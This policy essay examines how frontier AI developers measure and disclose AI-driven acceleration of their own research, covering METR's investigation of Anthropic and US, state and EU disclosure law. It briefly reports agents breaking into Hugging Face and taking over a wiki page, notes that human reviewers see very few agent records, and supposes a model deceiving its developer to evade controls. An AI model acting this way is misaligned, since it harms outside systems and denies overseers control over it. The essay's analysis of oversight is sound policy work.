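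OpenAI was fairly candid about the limits of these figures. AI research has many bottlenecks, so the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as any one of these numbers. Researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers. In September OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 40 of every 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 30 of the other 60, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere between 30% and 70%.

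Disclosing capability trends can reassure people as well as alarm them, and sceptics have found the figures useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than in well-known forecasts of rapid recursive self-improvement. He could not run the same test on Anthropic because it had not released such detailed data.

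Voluntary disclosure can also serve as marketing. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a post about how customers spend more on AI as it becomes more capable, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays. The post keeps the qualification that people still set research priorities, and appearing there doesn't make the figure less accurate. But a company that can use such figures in its marketing has a reason to prefer ones that increase.

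In November Pachocki published more sensitive information, OpenAI's internal pretraining metrics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes them as data that companies usually guard as a trade secret. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. *Log-perplexity* measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

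A small drop in the score can bring new abilities, as when the model at 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and that OpenAI does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He disclosed that OpenAI's scores had improved much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment and only partly because of automation.

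Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it ignores everything a company does after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Sharing it is still a good example of what a company can disclose without explaining its methods. Pachocki acknowledged that rivals would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

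### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company released this figure alongside three measurements meant to show how fast AI is developing. They cover the automation of research, the monitoring of agents and the computing power given to safety.

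The automation index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels:

- **AL0:** AI is not involved.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4:** AI leads, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works without people. It identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

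The 26% is the share of the work at AL4. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3, where Claude collaborates under close direction. The coding agent's three-day experiment would probably count as AL4, since the engineer gave the agent a question and stepped in only twice.

Anthropic used AI to make the ratings from internal records of its work, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. An AI rater might accept an agent's confident summary of its own work without checking it, or miss the hour an engineer spent fixing that work.

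The percentage also depends on what counts as a piece of work. If a researcher has AI lead nine ten-minute jobs and spends two weeks on a project without it, AI has led 90% of her tasks, but those tasks took only about 2% of her working time. A company free to choose its measure could truthfully report either figure.

An outsider can check whether the scale is sensible and whether the figure rises from one report to the next, but can't check the ratings themselves, because the Slack messages are private. If Anthropic keeps its method the same, the trend should be more informative than any single number, because errors that stay constant largely cancel out. An auditor could check the ratings with fairly little work by rating 200 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the company's ratings. If the true figure were 26%, her estimate would usually be within about six percentage points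 of it, which is accurate enough to show that the share was not really 10%.

According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, people look at very little of this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One automated system checks their actions beforehand, and another reads records of their work afterwards. The second system flags around 100,000 records a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automated review, and passes about 50 to human reviewers. People therefore examine roughly one record in one to two million through this process. Anthropic also reported that safety received about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research, twice its share of AI research overall.

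Outsiders can sometimes infer more than a company tells them. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this figure to estimate how much coding agents had increased each researcher's output. Output need not have risen as much as the amount of code, because writing code is only part of the job. But assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implied that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree and that Claude, not a second person, checked his mathematics. The assumption about the code is also doubtful, since AI can easily write more lines than it needs.

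### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google's executives and its published safety report gave different impressions in October 2026. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said that Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement and that its Gemini models were already helping to build the next Gemini. The safety report on Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article about the contrast, sets out the evidence in the report:

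- The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists.
- AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people checked every change before release.
- The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.
- Argon solved about half of the tasks in an internal test.
- An index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before.

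The last figures show the rate of improvement rising by about 30%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence both for and against acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The survey of 12 people is also too small to establish whether progress accelerated.

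By the end of November the company's tone had changed. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' capabilities. He said that people would continue to oversee the process. He may be right, since Google had released other models after Argon and the situation could have changed in six weeks. But he made the claim in a newspaper interview, without measurements like those in the October report. The interview alone would leave a reader thinking Google was much closer to RSI than the report alone would.

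The share of new code written by AI is Google's best-known measure but one of its least useful. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later, and has since reached 75%. It cannot rise much further, whatever happens to the pace of research, and it covers code for all of Google's products. The share of changes that staff delegate entirely to agents is a better guide because it can still rise a lot.

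Some of what outsiders know about Meta comes from internal documents. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Meta wanted 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of their code in the first half of 2026. This target shows how strongly managers wanted automation, but not how much they achieved or whether research went faster.

### System cards and risk reports

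When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic has begun to include estimates of how much its progress has sped up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. These estimates are useful, but a system card comes out only when the model is released, so the coding-agent team's card would not appear until the spring.

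A company can publish a *risk report* without releasing a product. The report assesses the dangers from the company's models, including those it uses internally. Anthropic published one in February 2026 with a section on the risks of automated research, and METR reviewed it. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

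The report was also going out of date. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusions did not extend to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR wrote this second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside criticism therefore seems to have improved the report, but only because Anthropic had allowed an outside reviewer to check it.

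Anthropic published another risk report in August and gave METR a private version. After comparing both with other internal data, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is evidence that a voluntary report can mislead the public about the pace of research, even when the company is more open than most. METR did not accuse Anthropic of understating the acceleration deliberately, but readers of the public version could not have discovered the understatement themselves.

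### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has conducted the most thorough outside investigation of a company's research so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied Anthropic's records on training and computing, saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. It published its findings on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models.

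METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, not from work it did alone. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

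The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

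In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR called the answers very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company. An announcement based on that poll would have overstated the company's acceleration about sixfold.

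Unreleased models explain why METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, and METR's report identifies them only by the code names Models 2, 3 and 4. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when these models are included. Someone who studied only Anthropic's released products could reasonably have concluded that progress was steady, and a disclosure duty that began at release would not have revealed the acceleration either.

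Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

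This is a good argument for withholding methods, but the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration and from publishing its analysis of possible bottlenecks. A more precise estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving would help a rival catch up much less than the methods would. Anthropic might have withheld it because it was commercially sensitive, especially since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, but commercial interest is a weaker reason for secrecy than public safety.

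Even with the redactions, the report let outsiders hold Anthropic to its own safety policy. That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Without METR's figures, nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask about this. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, with further safety measures.

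He also said that the investigation was separate from the *embedded evaluators* whom Anthropic has promised to admit. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. They could notice a result like the coding agent's within days, whereas METR's visit ended after 11 weeks. Whether they can tell the public more than METR did will depend on who has final approval over what they publish.

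Other companies have also allowed outside access, but for a different purpose. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine confidential evidence (METR's summary is in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). The investigators assessed whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR would publish, but none could edit the conclusions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had described the plan to assess each developer as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The same arrangement could be used to compare how fast the four companies' research is accelerating,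 which would be more informative than figures that each company had designed for itself.

### Incidents

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published data, some of it unflattering, on how the resulting restrictions had affected its own research. In August it tightened the rules for work on its most capable models, the Astra class. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments on those models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total computing for this kind of training dropped by only about 2%. The restrictions had mostly moved work to other models, which is important for anyone proposing a pause in future.

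Yet in early September, according to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. The omission may have been an oversight, or someone may have thought the incident too minor to report, but either way the public learned about it from someone else. When reporting is voluntary, a month without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that the company decided not to disclose what did.

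### Comparing the companies

The table compares four developers on what they or their reviewers have made public.

| Company | Aim | Progress measures | Unreleased models | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Agent-workdays, spending, task success, interventions, log-perplexity | Disclosed a log-perplexity score for one | METR tested internal models |
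| Anthropic | Slower capability gains across the industry | Share of research at each automation level, agent monitoring, safety computing, acceleration estimates | METR described three under code names | METR's 11-week investigation; embedded evaluators promised |
| Google DeepMind | Artificial general intelligence, with human oversight | AI-written code, fully delegated changes, index of 92 tests | Brin said Google would soon be a couple of models past Argon | METR tested internal models |
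| Meta | More AI use by its engineers | Internal targets, known from company documents | METR tested some | METR's Frontier Risk Report |

Anthropic's entry looks odd because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace while the company's own pace doubled. He may sincerely want everyone to slow down together but be unwilling to do it alone. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call, but a company can do that without revealing how fast its own research is moving. The founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu has spoken of models improving the company's systems, which shows where the work is heading but provides no figure that others can track.

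Readers cannot rank the companies from these measures because each measures something different. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, agents handle 11.9% of code changes alone at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. One laboratory could report all three numbers in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards common terms by using classifications from Epoch AI. Anthropic uses Epoch's scale of automation, while OpenAI uses its list of research phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. If both companies used both classifications, a reader could see whether AI was leading the choice of experiments or only writing the code.

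Each company can also drop a measure when it becomes embarrassing. OpenAI says it will keep reporting on its progress towards RSI while protecting "security and proprietary information", and it decides what falls under that exception. It has asked for a rule requiring every developer to track its own progress publicly. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want this, since a company that publishes alone helps its rivals without learning anything about them.

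## What must developers disclose by law, and what would proposed rules add?

None of the main laws on frontier AI in force in December 2026 would require the coding-agent team's company to tell the public that its agent had run AI experiments for three days. Some of these laws cover models that companies use only internally, but they mostly require companies to inform officials, not the public. They also concern the risk of disaster, so a company that sees no such risk in a successful experiment may have nothing to report.

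### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes the original training as well as later improvements, so the law covers the coding agent even if the team's own change took very little computing. These large developers must:

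1. publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally
2. publish a report when they release a new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule
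4. report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The quarterly summary comes closest to what a duty of trajectory disclosure would require of the coding-agent team, because it does not depend on a release. But it covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An agent that runs training experiments at an engineer's request has done none of these things.

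Someone who fears recursive self-improvement would argue that the result makes a later loss of control more likely. A company whose safety policy treats accelerating AI research as a danger, as Anthropic's does, would therefore probably assess the result and then have to summarise the assessment. Another company could decide in good faith that there was nothing to assess. The public would not see any summary, because California exempts these summaries from its public records law. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with company names removed, but it would not cover the three-day experiment, which was not an incident.

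SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer that falsely told legislators its agents could not do AI research might breach this rule, but only if the statement was about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes.

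California's officials still have to decide how strictly to apply these requirements, including what counts as a reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that these choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Other states have already followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts much of the Californian approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. The shorter deadline does not affect the coding agent, which has caused no incident.

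Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An audit could reveal that a company had not assessed its agents' research ability as promised. But a company that never made that promise could pass the audit without anyone mentioning the three-day experiment.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. This notice can come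 months before a release. Officials would learn from it that the company was training a large model, but not what the model could do.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on its risks. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider, so the report would probably cover the coding agent's new skill. The AI Office would receive the report shortly before the spring launch.

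The Code also requires signatories to estimate, with reasons, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest *risk tier* any of their models has reached. A company might, for example, define a tier for agents that can do a week of AI research unaided and estimate that it will reach that tier in late 2027. This is the closest any rule in these laws comes to requiring trajectory disclosure. But each company defines its own tiers, the estimate can span a wide range of dates, and the public may see only a summary of the framework.

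The Act might not cover the three-day result until release, because it exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. But if the company had improved a model it already sold in Europe, it would have to keep its risk assessment up to date. A new model kept inside the laboratory would get less scrutiny, even if it was much more capable.

### Securities law

Of the rules covered here, only US securities rules routinely require companies to tell the public about good news. A listed company must publish annual and quarterly reports that discuss known trends reasonably likely to affect its financial results. It must also announce certain events within four business days. The list of these events has included serious cyberattacks since December 2023, but it does not include research breakthroughs.

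A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude. Suppose the coding agent has a 10% chance of adding $20 billion to a company's annual profit, which is now $10 billion. The expected gain is $2 billion, or 20% of current profit, and investors would want to know about it.

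Even so, a company need not disclose a fact merely because it is material. The Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not breach the main antifraud rule, although a half-truth can. The company could therefore say nothing about the agent until a filing required it to discuss the subject. But if it told investors that its agents still needed constant supervision, it would have to correct that impression. This duty to correct closely matches the argument from candour.

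Securities disclosure rules have begun to matter more for frontier AI. Alphabet and Meta are already listed, and in November 2026 Common Dreams described Anthropic's share offering as anticipated. A company that offers shares to the public must describe its business and main risks in a public document. But securities law is designed to protect investors, so a result that made superintelligence much more likely could be immaterial if it left next year's profit unchanged. A private company with no plans to sell shares would not have to disclose anything to the public under these rules.

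| Law | In effect | What prompts disclosure | Recipient | Notice of the three-day result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework, release, quarterly summary, incident | Public and Office of Emergency Services | In a confidential summary, if the company assessed it as a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Public and state financial regulator | Probably the same as in California |
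| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | Independent auditor | Not because of the audit alone |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 | Model size, framework, release, incident | AI Office, with some public summaries | Probably only near release, if the model is new |
| US securities rules | Antifraud rule since 1942 | Share sales, regular reports, listed events | Investors and the public | Only if it is material and a filing covers the subject |

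### Reporting progress as well as danger

These laws mostly require companies to report dangers, and the simplest way to fill the gap would be to make them report progress too. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disagree about much of AI policy, but in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they proposed that developers tell the public when they first see a major new capability, even if they have not released the model. This would be trajectory disclosure, because a company would not have to explain how it achieved the capability. The proposal would cover the coding agent if the company's safety plan listed three days of AI research as a major capability, so the company would have some control over what it had to announce.

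Representative George Whitesides and his Republican colleague Pat Harrigan have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in Congress. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to monitor how well AI systems develop later ones. According to Whitesides's office, evaluators could request a company's internal metrics on AI-driven development, including its estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and its methods for making them.

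The request power fits the coding-agent team well, but evaluators have to know what to ask for. It comes from testing agreements between the government and developers, so a company without an agreement might never receive a request. The bill would also add a standard test of autonomous AI research to federal pre-release evaluations. Officials could compare the results across companies, but the coding agent would be tested only when its launch was near.

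Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework in October 2026 that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving Washington a closer look at AI's role, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A standing duty is better than a power to request information because the company knows about a surprising result before anyone else could think to ask about it. But if the rule only requires companies to disclose "how they use AI", they could describe their tools and policies and leave out how well the agents work, so it would need to require specific figures on agent performance.

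### Reporting on a schedule

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (2025) that companies should report on a regular schedule instead of whenever they release a model. Companies are usually in a hurry before a release, so if they have to finish a safety report first, managers will press staff to do it quickly. Requirements tied to releases also miss models that a company uses internally for months, and they give it a small reason to keep those models internal for longer. A quarterly deadline avoids these problems because no launch has to wait for a report.

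A quarterly report can quickly become out of date. The coding agent's working time grew at least eighteenfold in six months, which at a steady rate is a little more than fourfold every three months. Just before a new report came out, legislators could be relying on a figure only a quarter of the true one.

A rule could combine regular reports with prompt notice of large changes. If companies had to give notice whenever the length of task their agents could manage doubled, the coding-agent team's company would have reported about every six weeks. Regular reports would still be useful because companies would have to say when nothing had changed, and someone could later check that claim.

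### Which companies and models?

The thresholds in these laws exempt some of the developers whose disclosures might matter most to people worried about superintelligence. California's main duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most prominent federal bill on frontier AI, has a milder version of this problem. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and took in more than $50 million. A company devoted entirely to automating AI research could spend $10 billion and still fall outside the definition if it had no customers.

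The computing threshold creates another gap, which automated research could widen. Suppose training a model of a certain ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If agents find a method that needs a third as many, a company could train an equally capable model with about 0.67 × 10²⁶, below the 10²⁶ threshold. The July text would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would make sense if today's large models came to seem harmless, but it would be the wrong response to better algorithms. Congress could instead cover any company whose agents reach a certain score on a test of AI research, however much computing the company used.

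The broadest duty would require companies to publish all their research, as academics are expected to. Outsiders could then add up many small improvements, but every rival would also get the methods. Disclosing a company-wide figure, such as the share of research that AI leads, would give the public much of the benefit while revealing far less to rivals.

### What Congress was considering in December 2026

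Federal legislation began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act.

The July text resembles California's law. Large developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they decide whether to use a model internally, and would hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed it. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same, so the coding agent's result would again fall outside it. The bill does more about incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of its four triggers for an incident report require no harm, and that developers would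 have 72 hours to report instead of the 15 days in the earlier draft. A model that deceived its developer to get around its controls could therefore be reportable before anyone was hurt. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers, so people would at least know whose reports to expect.

The drawback of the July bill was that it would have replaced state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. California could have lost its quarterly summaries of internal risks unless federal rules preserved them. A new version, which Trahan outlined on 19 November, would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

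Trahan's revision also adds disclosure and audit requirements for RSI, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup describes RSI as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. The coding agent worked for three days with two interventions, so its work might well count. But if the duty covers only AI that helps to build the company's next model, an experiment done out of an engineer's curiosity could fall outside it until someone used the result to build that model.

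Two other bills appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. A licence gives the regulator much more power than a reporting rule does, but because a company would need one only to release a model, it might not reveal the coding agent's result before the spring.

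Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with formal support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised incident reporting, safety frameworks and greater transparency. Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

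Evaluators inside the company would solve the timing problem better than any report could, and would make it harder for the company to decide that the three-day result was unimportant. But they would not necessarily inform the public. They could help the government set a limit, and voters might learn about the limit without learning what prompted it.

Most of SAFE's measures would also take effect 18 months after signing. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but these are a poor way to find out how research is going. A simple reporting duty could begin much sooner, since companies already collect many of the figures it would require.

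Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the case that prompted it.

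### What Anthropic and the White House proposed

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes independent evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The listed risks and the thresholds for harm closely follow California's law.

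Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies it had been advocating since June. As a disclosure rule, the draft would do little for people worried about automated research. An evaluator who saw the coding agent work for three days would have found no imminent risk of a listed kind, and so no reason to use the 72-hour channel.

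Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November would go further. According to Common Dreams, besides the speed limit on RSI, it includes embedded evaluators and mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys one internally. Under these rules, someone would have to assess the coding agent's risks before the company used it routinely for research. The second Anthropic proposal, which came out about six weeks after the first, fits the company's own warnings much better.

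The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary commitments, but it is now setting deadlines. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on superintelligence has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This could give outsiders access more than a year before Illinois requires its first audit. How much that access adds to disclosure depends on what the auditors examine and whether they can publish their findings. If they check only whether a company follows its own safety policy, they could approve everything without reporting the pace of its research.

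None of these federal bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. This helps the sponsors of the newer bills, most of whom are Democrats, though President Trump could veto anything they pass.

### Objections to mandatory reports

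A company that must report its agents' research ability may decide not to measure it. California's quarterly summary makes this easy because the company has to summarise an assessment only if it made one. The risk is greater under a bill like SAFE, where a bad result could lead to a limit on the company's growth, than under a pure disclosure rule, where it would lead mainly to publicity.

Companies have to measure their agents somehow, since managers need to know whether the agents are worth the computing they use. But companies could avoid the particular test that a law names, or change how people work with the agents. The engineer intervened twice during the coding agent's three days of work, which split it into three stretches averaging 24 hours. If the company had told the engineer to check in every six hours, it could have reported that the agent worked for only six hours at a time,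 even though the agent would have been just as capable.

The best answer is to require developers to take the measurement as well as report it, and to let an outsider repeat it. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued in its comments on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. This is a good reason not to base heavy penalties on small differences between companies, but a weaker reason to wait. A regulator could begin with a few crude figures and improve them each year, and companies have no strong reason to agree on common methods until somebody requires them to.

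Critics also expect rushed, uninformative paperwork. Short deadlines make this worse, since a team with 72 hours to explain an incident may send little more than a guess. For a research result, a company could report the basic figures within two weeks in a half-page notice, then explain them in its next quarterly report. Lawyers would probably still add pages of qualifications, as they do in securities filings, so the rule should require a standard table of the figures at the beginning.

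Trade secrets are the companies' most serious concern. SB 53 lets developers redact them from published documents, along with details that would endanger security, if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the complete version for five years. The FRONTIER text also allows redactions with written justifications and provides a secure way to submit sensitive material. These protections are necessary, but a company could use them to remove figures that the public needs. Legislators could prevent this by listing a few items that nobody may redact, such as the length of the longest research task and the number of interventions.

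Secrets can also leak from the government. An agency that held every developer's training methods would be an obvious target for foreign spies and for companies hoping to hire its staff. It would be a much less valuable target if it held only figures on progress, which is a reason to collect methods only when officials need them for an investigation.

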